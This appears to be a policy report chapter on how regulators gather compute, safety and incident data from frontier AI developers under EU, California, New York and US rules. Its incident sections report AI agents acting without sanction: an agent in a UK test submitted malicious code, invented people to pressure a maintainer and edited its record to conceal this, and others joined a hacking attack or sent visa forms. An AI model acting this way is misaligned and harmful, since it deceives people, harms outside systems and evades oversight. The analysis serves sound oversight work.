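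A request still produces only the company's own account. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups and researchers wrote that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

### Staffing the AI Office

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary reply by Virkkunen reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan counted slightly fewer people in the unit, 36, on the eve of enforcement. The office has grown since December 2024, when *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) put its staff at around 85, with only about 30 working on the Act. Voss, a member of the European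 Parliament, wanted more than 200.

With 40 people and 30 companies, the unit would have about 1.3 officials per company if it did nothing else. Each company may send technical reports on several models, written by people who know those models far better than any official does.

Pour Demain, a non-profit think tank, found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the work ahead. It recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. That is roughly four times the present safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission has advertised 40 new contract positions in two units of the office. Even if all 40 went to supervising models, they and the present safety unit would total only about half of Pour Demain's figure. The office also enforces the Act's rules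 for AI systems built into very large online platforms.

The EU AI Office has strong legal powers but too few staff, and money is part of the reason. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* compares the office's €46.5 million with the £100 million that the UK AI Security Institute had at its start. The institute also avoided much of the usual civil service bureaucracy, and at least two people left the AI Office for it in 2025. However, the institute cannot compel anyone to answer its questions.

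### California's "trust but verify" law

California's SB 53 leaves more to the companies, which write their own safety rules because they hold much of the expertise. Public bodies then check the results, an approach that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe as "trust but verify". New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote their report to guide officials through the choices that SB 53 leaves open, such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports.

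The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning. A *large* frontier developer and its affiliates also had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers have to publish a safety framework and send CalOES, the state's disaster agency, summaries of the risks from internal use.

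The revenue test exempts small companies, but it also exempts well-funded companies that sell nothing. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors, train a model with 10^27 operations and use it only for its own research. Because it had no revenue, it would not have to send CalOES summaries of that internal use.

SB 53 also bans false statements. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, and a large one may not mislead anyone about whether it follows its own framework. This matters for data collection because it attaches a legal risk to figures that companies would otherwise publish freely. The ban has three weak points:

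- It does not apply to a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.
- It covers catastrophic risk and the framework, so a company that misstated its compute allocation might not break it.
- The clause on penalties names only large frontier developers. A smaller one can break the ban without facing the civil penalty.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill originally allowed up to $10 million, and late amendments added the good-faith exemption.

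SB 53 grants few of the powers needed to verify what developers report. CalOES reviews incident reports and receives the summaries, but it has no right under the law to demand the test results behind them. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the Attorney General brings a case and seeks documents through the court.

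CalOES also has to compete with AI companies for staff. One person who worked on the report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues has since joined CalOES, another has joined Anthropic and a third has joined OpenAI.

In New York, the new Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT) office will run the register and oversee the companies, while a research centre at the state university in Binghamton evaluates advanced systems and helps DIGIT review the safety frameworks. A university can probably hire machine learning researchers more easily than a state office. Chip Dispatch notes that New York would not give details of how it will act against companies that fail to register.

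### Collecting by agreement, or under older laws

The US federal government has no comparable AI statute. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework, mainly about cybersecurity. National security agencies will use classified tests to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*. The order requires no licence or test, and the government cannot stop a release. It adds to agreements that several developers already had with CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce.

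The law firm WilmerHale advises its clients to negotiate which materials they share, for how long and with whom. If they do, the government will get different information from different companies and will struggle to compare it. The firm also expects that the voluntary terms may become part of procurement standards and contracts. That would give companies that want to sell to the government a strong reason to take part.

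Voluntary access can still produce evidence that a demand for documents would not. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an account of capability tests in which it had recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The institute observed these cases directly, whereas an official who relies on documents sees only what the company noticed and wrote down.

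Private bodies collect data from public material or with a company's permission. Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute without anyone's consent, using published papers and what outsiders know of a company's chips. METR got inside access to Anthropic, but on the company's terms, which included redactions. Neither can punish a company for a false answer, but both can publish quickly and can study a company without first proving that a law covers it.

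The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, does not need an AI law to demand documents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC can demand far more than CalOES can, regardless of how much compute a company has used. But it investigates possible violations, such as a company misleading customers about its safeguards, so its powers are poorly suited to regularly counting every developer's chips.

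Many countries rely on older institutions. Four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates that predate general-purpose AI.

### Finding the companies that the law covers

Under all the laws based on compute, officials need to know that a company is covered before they can demand the facts that would show it, a circular problem that Kwon and Casper identified. Schwab and colleagues ran into the same problem when deciding which countries host a frontier developer. They had to use published outside estimates of training compute, which put France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere below California's threshold. Such estimates are good enough for a research sample, but a company could easily contest a fine based on them.

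The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed federal law, would give officials a stronger power to demand information by letting them request a company's code, data and model weights. Officials would still have to know which company to ask, as Kwon and Casper point out, and they would have no reason to ask about a system that nobody outside the company has seen.

The EU partly avoids the problem because its law places some duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, so the AI Office can question a known provider about a model without first proving that it passed 10^25 FLOP. Providers also have to tell the Commission once they know that a model in development will count among the most advanced. It is less clear whether the law covers companies that have put nothing on the European market. Kwon and Casper think the Act probably reaches systems that a company puts into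 service for its own use, but the Act exempts those built solely for scientific research and development, and a company could argue that this exemption covers its internal research model.

Registration, which New York requires but California does not, is the easiest remedy. It depends on companies coming forward, but revenue of $500 million is hard to hide, so officials can list the large AI companies themselves and write to any that have not registered. A legislature could also require every AI company above that revenue to state each year whether it had trained a model above the threshold. A false denial would then be an offence in itself, and officials could ask without first proving that the law covered the company. A rich laboratory with no revenue would still not be covered unless the law also counted spending on computing.

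California may move in this direction. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

Reports by cloud providers would not depend on the developer's honesty. Performing 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 operations per second running at 40% utilisation. If a law made cloud companies report only customers who used that much in a year, a developer could avoid being reported by dividing the work equally among three providers, each of which would see only 23 million chip-hours. The reporting threshold would therefore have to be much lower, perhaps 10 million, and an official would have to add up each customer's totals across providers.

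At that level the reports would include many companies that train nothing large. A business that uses 10,000 chips all year to serve its customers uses nearly 88 million chip-hours without training anything. A regulator can use cloud reports to learn which companies to question, which it doesn't currently know, but not to show that a company crossed the threshold. The reports also omit developers that own their data centres, including some of the largest developers.

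Whistleblowers can reveal what no outside record shows. SB 53 protects employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster and knows how many operations it has performed may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments also removed protections for contractors, according to the Assembly's analysis. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protections in New York's act.

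The EU has widened its reporting channels. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), anyone working with a provider can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool. Businesses that build products on another company's model have a separate channel. They are unlikely to know how much compute the model took, but they may notice if it does not behave as documented.

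### What a fine deters

A company that thinks only about money will misreport if the gain is larger than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If a regulator catches one false report in five, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of 0.2 × $1 million = $200,000, so it deters only misreporting worth less than that.

| Maximum fine | Deters misreporting worth less than, at a 20% chance of detection |
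|---|---|
| $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York) | $200,000 |
| $3 million (later violations in New York) | $600,000 |
| $10 million (California's original bill) | $2 million |
| $250,000 a day for 90 days, or $22.5 million (proposed US law) | $4.5 million |
| 3% of a €10 billion turnover, or €300 million (EU) | €60 million |

According to Mills, the daily fine comes from a bill introduced by Senators Schatz and Warner in September 2026 that would also create an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce.

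A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in about $27 million a day, so California's maximum fine is less than an hour of its revenue. If an honest report would delay a product by even a week, the fine would hardly affect the company's decision. The European maximum is a share of turnover, so it grows with the company. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, 3% is less than €15 million, so the maximum stays at €15 million, which is 30% of a year's sales for a start-up with a turnover of €50 million.

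The arithmetic leaves out several factors. Nobody knows the real chance of detection. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, especially for a first offence, so every figure in the table is too generous. But California's limit applies per violation, so four false quarterly summaries might cost $4 million. A company caught lying may also lose customers, investors and staff, and the Commission can order a model off the European market.

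A small fine limits how much better detection can deter misreporting. If California hired enough inspectors to catch three false reports in five, a $1 million fine would deter misreporting worth up to $600,000. Even if it caught every one, the limit would be $1 million. Under the maximum European fine, a company with a turnover of €10 billion would face an expected loss of €6 million even if the AI Office caught only one false report in fifty.

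## Deciding how often developers report

An accurate report can mislead officials within a few months. By Anthropic's own rating, Claude led about 1% of the company's research and development in early 2026 and 26% in August. A regulator that asked for this number once a year, in February, would have relied on the 1% figure until the following February.

Asking for everything every month would be wasteful, because some facts stay the same once a model is finished, while others can change in an afternoon. Regulators can choose among four schedules. (Incidents have their own, much shorter deadlines.)

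| Schedule | Figures it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Once per model | Final training compute, training data, test results | Can miss models that the developer never releases |
| At fixed intervals | Compute allocation, AI's share of research, number of agents | Figures go out of date between reports |
| When a figure crosses a threshold | Training compute of a model in development | The developer has to notice the crossing and admit it |
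| Continuously | Permissions of agents, use of chips during a training run | Someone has to watch the data |

### Reports on each model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses, and large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. It doesn't have to cover training compute or training data, although both suit a one-off report. Because the law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model that only its employees use.

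SB 53 also leaves a gap for updates, because it lets each large developer describe in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company could improve a model in ten small steps and treat none of them as large enough to report. A regulator could prevent this by assessing all the changes since the last report together.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice has similar triggers. Companies that sign it send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models before putting it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP, and they assess risks at least every 12 months. They also repeat the risk process before a significant update, as CSET notes. Signatories keep an up-to-date standard form with basic facts such as compute and energy use, and give it to the AI Office on request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview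 of the Code of Practice*. This means officials have fewer routine filings to handle, but they have to know when to request the form.

### Notices at a threshold

*Article 52* of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The notice must include information showing that the threshold has been or will be met. The provider may also use the notice to argue that its model is an exception.

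The words about knowing in advance could make the notice due before training starts. At a steady pace, a 52-day training run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP passes the European threshold on day 15, so a deadline that ran only from the crossing would fall on day 29, more than halfway through the training. But the developer knew the size of the run when it reserved the chips. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces the Act's explanation, says that training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance.

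Officials may still struggle to prove when a company "knew", though a budget approval or a chip reservation would be decent evidence. A single threshold also produces only one notice, so the regulator wouldn't learn from it whether the developer's next model uses twice as much compute or fifty times as much. A series of thresholds, each double the last, would keep the regulator's information current without fixed reporting dates.

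### Quarterly and monthly reports

SB 53 requires a large developer to send CalOES a summary of risk from internal use every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. The summaries are therefore not always quarterly, though they are usually described that way, and the clause gives CalOES no say in the schedule. The requirement covers "any assessment", so a company that carried out none in a given quarter could argue that it had nothing to send.

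The US Commerce Department proposed a firmer quarterly schedule in September 2024. Companies would have had to notify its Bureau of Industry and Security if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, acquiring a fast-networked computing cluster with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, or planning to do either within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act and an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

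The six-month forecast was probably the best part of the proposal. A cluster at the proposed limit, running at 40% utilisation, performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations in about 29 days, so a company could start and finish a training run of that size between two quarterly reports. A forecast would have warned officials beforehand, although companies' plans change and nobody can verify a plan the way they can verify a log.

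California may go further with the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. The bill would require the largest developers to publish monthly reports. These would show how a company splits its compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, say the reports would also cover what the models can do and include staff surveys on how much AI speeds up their work. They support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors.

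SB 27 would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker expects five companies to qualify, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). From April 2027, the bill would also cap the share of compute these companies may spend on frontier research and development, though the percentage has not yet been filled in. CalOES would review the cap every quarter. If developers reported monthly, CalOES would have about three new figures from each company at every review.

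White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that independent evaluators would verify the monthly figures, but Lifland and colleagues point out that verification becomes mandatory only on 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect. They add that the regulator would have no auditing power of its own before then. Each developer could also choose how to measure its operations. Until verification begins, California would be enforcing the cap with frequent self-reported figures that it could not check. Verifying even one report per company in that period seems more useful than receiving all of them unverified.

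A companion bill, AB 1, comes closer to continuous reporting because it would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement". An evaluator inside the company could notice on the same day that agents had gained permission to launch training runs, while a monthly report might mention it five weeks later, if the form covered it.

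### How quickly a figure goes out of date

Suppose a quantity doubles every T months. A report describes it on a certain date and reaches the regulator after a lag. The regulator then relies on that report until the next one arrives, one reporting interval later. Just before that happens, the newest figure it holds is as old as the interval and the lag together, and the true value has grown by a factor of

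2^((interval + lag) / T)

Quarterly reports with one month's lag are at most four months old. If T is nine months, the factor is 2^(4/9), or about 1.4.

| Doubling time | Monthly, one month's lag | Quarterly, one month's lag | Yearly, three months' lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2 | 13.5 |

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of software tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people, doubles roughly every four months. That doubling time may now be shorter, because in November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. If it has fallen to two months, a quarterly figure can be out of date by a factor of four.

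The formula assumes smooth growth, which is more realistic for the whole industry than for one company. A developer's computing power may stay flat for months and then double when a data centre opens. The formula also does not work for percentages. Claude's 26% share of Anthropic's research, for example, cannot double twice more without passing 100%.

Officials can rearrange the formula to choose an interval. Suppose a regulator would act if a figure reached some limit. The figure will get there after T × log2(limit / last reported figure) months, where log2 gives the number of doublings still to go. The next report has to arrive early enough for the regulator to do something about it, so

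interval ≤ T × log2(limit / last reported figure) − lag − time needed to act

Suppose the doubling time is nine months, the lag is one month and the regulator needs three months to act. A company at a quarter of the limit is two doublings, or 18 months, away from it. Subtracting the four months for the lag and the regulator's action leaves 14, so a yearly report is enough. At half the limit, five months remain after the subtraction, so reports need to be quarterly. At 80%, the company is only 2.9 months from the limit, which is less than the four months needed. No reporting interval is short enough then, and the regulator needs advance notice, like the EU's. With a doubling time of four months, the regulator already needs advance notice at half the limit.

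Some figures, such as those officials collect to follow a trend, have no limit attached. For these, officials can replace the ratio in the formula with the largest error they would accept, and leave out the time needed to act. If they accept a figure that is out of date by a factor of 1.5, the longest interval is 4.3 months for a nine-month doubling time and 1.3 months for a four-month one. In practice, developers would report quarterly in the first case and monthly in the second.

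Cutting the lag by a month helps exactly as much as cutting the interval by a month, and it requires no extra reports. A regulator that wants fresher data should probably try cutting the lag first.

### What frequent reports cost

Growth is harder to distinguish from measurement error over shorter reporting periods. A quantity that doubles every nine months grows by about 8% in a month. If a developer's monthly figure can be off by 10% in either direction, the change from one month to the next shows almost nothing about the trend. Over a quarter the quantity grows by 26%, which is easier to distinguish from the error.

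Noise causes more trouble when a legal limit applies to each reporting period. Under a 50% cap on the share of compute used for research and development, a developer might use 70% in the two months of every six when it trains a large model, and 40% in the other four. Its average would be exactly 50%, but its monthly reports would show two violations. Applying the cap to a six-month rolling average would fix that but slow detection. If the developer went from a steady 40% to 70% and stayed there, the average would not exceed the cap until the third month.

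How much work a report takes developers depends on what it contains. A company that logs which team uses which chips can report its compute allocation each month more or less automatically once it has written the software. A written risk assessment takes skilled people about as long the twelfth time as the first, and staff who answer the same survey every month will soon stop thinking about their answers. SB 27 would be easier to defend if it kept compute allocation monthly and moved the surveys to twice a year.

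Officials' time may be scarcer still. Suppose checking one report properly takes 30 working days and an examiner works 220 days a year. Five developers reporting monthly would send 60 reports a year, enough work for about eight examiners, while quarterly reports would need about three. For the 30 or so companies that the EU's AI Office wrote to in August, monthly reports would take 49 examiners, more people than work in the office's whole AI safety unit. Each check would also take six weeks, so an examiner working alone on one company would still be checking January's report when February's arrived.

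Checking a random sample takes much less work. If examiners picked two of each developer's twelve monthly reports after the developer had filed them, one or two people could handle the ten checks a year needed for five developers. A company that falsified three of its twelve reports would have a 45% chance of having at least one of them checked.

### The comparison with banks

Banks in the United States file a standard set of accounts, known as a call report, every quarter, usually within 30 days of the quarter's end. The middle column of the table above uses the same interval and lag. If a bank's assets grow by 5% a year, its newest report is at most about 1.6% out of date. On the same schedule, a figure for computing capacity could be 36% out of date.

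Banking also has quantities that change too quickly for quarterly reports. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023. The Federal Reserve collects data on available cash and funding from the largest banks every business day, but most balance sheet data only quarterly. AI regulators could likewise collect fast-changing data more often than the rest.

Reports should cover totals for the whole period, because developers could manipulate figures for a single day. In 2008 Lehman Brothers moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet just before the end of a quarter and took it back soon afterwards, because its accounts covered only its position on the closing date. Similarly, a developer that had to report only how it allocated compute on the last day of each quarter could lend chips to its safety team for a week to make the team's share look larger.

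The comparison with banks fails because developers' figures are harder to verify. Banks follow accounting rules that took decades to settle, and examiners can inspect their books. A loan between two banks appears in both banks' accounts, but no second company records how a developer divides the chips in its own data centre. Bank regulators can also compare thousands of institutions and investigate the outliers. With five developers, each counting in its own way, an unusual figure may only reflect a different method.

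## Collecting reports of incidents

Regulators can't wait for a quarterly report to learn of an accident, so they also collect incident reports, which companies file when something goes wrong. Incident reports can also be late. In May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent 20 visa applications through the US State Department's public web form. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). By then, more than four months had passed since the first application, though the department had processed none of them. Anthropic only discovered the incidents in late September, so a strict deadline running from discovery would have brought the report forward by a week or two at most.

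*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* identifies four choices in designing a reporting system: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who receives the reports.

The California Report recommends that incident reporting start with a tightly defined set of harms and widen later, because some systems in other fields collected so many reports that the important ones got lost. California's legislators have widened the state's data breach law this way several times. But a narrow definition misses accidents that nobody anticipated. The report also calls for criteria broad enough to catch those, though it doesn't fully explain how to do both.

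SB 53 requires an incident report to include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company can write such a report in an hour. The law doesn't require the cause, the model version or the number of people using the model, all of which an analyst would want.

**Who reports.** The California Legislature required developers to report incidents and allowed members of the public to do so. The California Report favours this mix, and also suggests exempting developers from some mandatory reporting if they test a model thoroughly before release and publish a summary. That exemption looks unwise because the best-known incidents of summer 2026 happened during testing.

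Under the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, reports go to CalOES, which may pass them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, it must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The California Report suggests letting agencies share anonymised findings with other developers, who may have the same problem.

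### Definitions and deadlines

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Mostly events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, with some key definitions close to California's | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code |
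| US federal demand of October 2026 | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately |

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law firm O'Melveny explains that a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A developer whose weights are stolen therefore has nothing to report under the first category until the theft leads to death or injury.

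The first version of New York's RAISE Act went further, listing a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", according to Mondaq. Legislators then replaced the text and aligned some key definitions with California's, but kept the 72-hour deadline, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states can accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own, so that companies would not have to report the same event several times.

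The EU's code sets deadlines according to the type of harm. Companies that sign it have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death because it may still be spreading. Signatories then send updates, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Reporting in stages seems better than a single deadline, because after a few days a company rarely knows the cause but usually knows enough to warn someone.

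The federal demand followed Anthropic's disclosure about the visa applications. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, said AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called this "not optional". The full statement, which Curi and colleagues published, does not define an incident or specify a penalty. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the demand as covering "rogue behavior", but the statement's wording is broader and, taken literally, would include minor errors such as a chatbot getting a recipe wrong.

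### The UK test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using several models. It left internet access on and had the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off, to see the most the models could do. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes what staff then found.

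An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, then searched all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them.

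AISI told GitHub, the platform that hosts the project, and contacted other affected people. The legal news service Out-Law reports that AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day. AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and a study of the model's behaviour, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (AISI, 2026), on 23 October. None of the rules in the table above required AISI to do this, because they apply to developers and AISI was only testing the models. Any legal duty would have fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI, whose model took two of the 19 actions.

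The case would have met surprisingly few definitions:

| Definition | Did the case meet it? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not. AISI found no injury, and the agent deceived a maintainer, not its developer |
| RAISE Act, final version | Not yet in force, and probably not if it follows California here |
| RAISE Act, original version | Probably, if the behaviour showed a higher risk of critical harm |
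| EU AI Act | Probably not, since AISI found no real-world harm |
| EU code's "serious cybersecurity breach" | Arguable, because the main attack failed |
| US federal demand | Yes, but the government made it ten weeks later |
| OECD's definition of an AI incident | Probably not, because it requires harm or a violation of rights |
| AI Incident Database, a public archive | Yes, because it accepts "near harm" |

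A successful attack can also fall outside California's definition. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face that summer, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by Mission Local. At a hearing on 10 August, a CalOES official said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The public learned the details from OpenAI and outside investigators.

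Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules in September, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

A better definition would cover any unsanctioned action by a model against a person or system outside the organisation running it, whether or not it did harm. That would include the visa applications, the Hugging Face attack, the UK case and a false murder tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, but exclude ordinary chatbot mistakes. The duty to report should also apply to outside testers, who may be the first or only people to notice an incident.

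### Why counts mislead

CalOES must send the legislature its first annual report on incidents by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The total could be zero under SB 53's definition, even though many incidents occurred in 2026.

Larger totals are also hard to interpret. Suppose a regulator receives 30 reports in a year when 10 million people use a type of AI system, and 40 the next year, when 40 million do. The count has risen by a third, but the rate has fallen by two-thirds:

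- first year: 30 / 10 million = 3 incidents per million users
- second year: 40 / 40 million = 1 incident per million users

The rise in the count from 30 to 40 may be due to chance. If incidents happen independently, a count of 30 typically varies by about √30, or 5 to 6, so the two counts are not clearly different. The fall in the rate is much too large to be due to chance.

Dividing the number of reports by a measure of exposure, such as the number of users, fixes only part of the problem. The number of users is a poor measure for agents, since one person can run hundreds of them, and the number of tasks or hours of operation would be better. The share of incidents that people report can also change. Suppose there are 100 incidents one year and people report 20% of them, so the regulator sees 20. The next year there are 80 incidents, but a scandal has made people more alert and they report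 50%. The regulator then sees 40 reports, twice as many as before, even though incidents fell by a fifth.

Regulators also have to decide what counts as one incident. The UK case could be counted as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* page lists it as one incident with four reports. Runs are probably the best unit for comparing the two models, because AISI recorded how many runs each model had. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). Even these figures need care, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online.

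### What public databases contain

Researchers mostly rely on public databases because they lack access to official reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database, which had 657 incidents in May 2024, with AIAAIC, which had 905. Anyone can submit incidents to either database. Agarwal and Nene examined the data and submitted an incident to each to see how the process worked.

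Seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. One of the seven was "Anonymous", which could be many people, and another was AIAAIC, the other database. But four named people had supplied about half the total, so a drop in the count might only mean that one of them had submitted fewer incidents. The most common sources were American and British news outlets, led by *The Guardian*, so an accident that no journalist hears about is unlikely to appear.

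The two databases share only six fields: an identifier, headline, description, date, developer and deployer. The AI Incident Database has no fields for country or sector. AIAAIC has both, but it doesn't identify the people harmed the way the AI Incident Database does, or record who submitted an incident. Agarwal and Nene found that neither had enough detail to judge causes or severity properly. Even basic facts can differ from the original source. The AI Incident Database dates the start of the UK case to 26 July, while AISI says 25 July.

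Two incomplete lists of incidents can be used to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, users report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Users then reported 12 of the developers' 40 incidents, or 30%. If users report 30% of all incidents, the total is 30 / 0.3 = 100. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 are on neither. Ecologists use this method to count fish. It assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Famous incidents tend to be on both, which makes the estimate too low. The method also requires matching incidents between lists, which is hard when the lists share so few fields.

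### Does compulsory reporting encourage concealment?

A company has a reason to keep quiet about its accidents if it has to report them to an office that can fine it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, faced this problem when it started a voluntary reporting scheme in 1975 and pilots were wary of confessing to it. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and keeps them confidential. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

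Denmark's scheme is a better test because it is compulsory. In 2001 Denmark required aviation staff to report safety events, but made the reports confidential and protected people who filed them from punishment. Reports from air traffic control rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. These changes came together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but compulsion clearly did not stop people from reporting, and fear of punishment was probably the larger obstacle.

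Medicine shows that people also under-report when they have little to hide. The California Report cites evidence of low compliance with compulsory reporting of reactions to vaccines. In the early 1990s, the American system received reports of roughly 72% of polio cases caused by the oral vaccine, but under 1% of rashes after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Doctors notice polio, but they may not connect a rash with a vaccine or think it worth reporting. People will probably treat AI incidents the same way, reporting dramatic hacks but ignoring odd behaviour by an agent.

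Companies should get narrower protection than pilots, because a company that could escape every penalty by reporting would have less reason to prevent accidents. A reasonable compromise would waive regulatory fines for an incident that a company reports on time, keep fines for incidents it conceals, and leave victims free to sue. SB 53 offers confidentiality but no such waiver. New York's civil penalties also apply to a large developer that fails to report an incident, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

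The federal arrangement looks likely to discourage candid reporting, because one of the Super Intelligence Force's co-chairs also runs the FTC, which is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The federal testing centre CAISI would be a more natural recipient of reports because it can't fine anyone, much as NASA is for reports from pilots.

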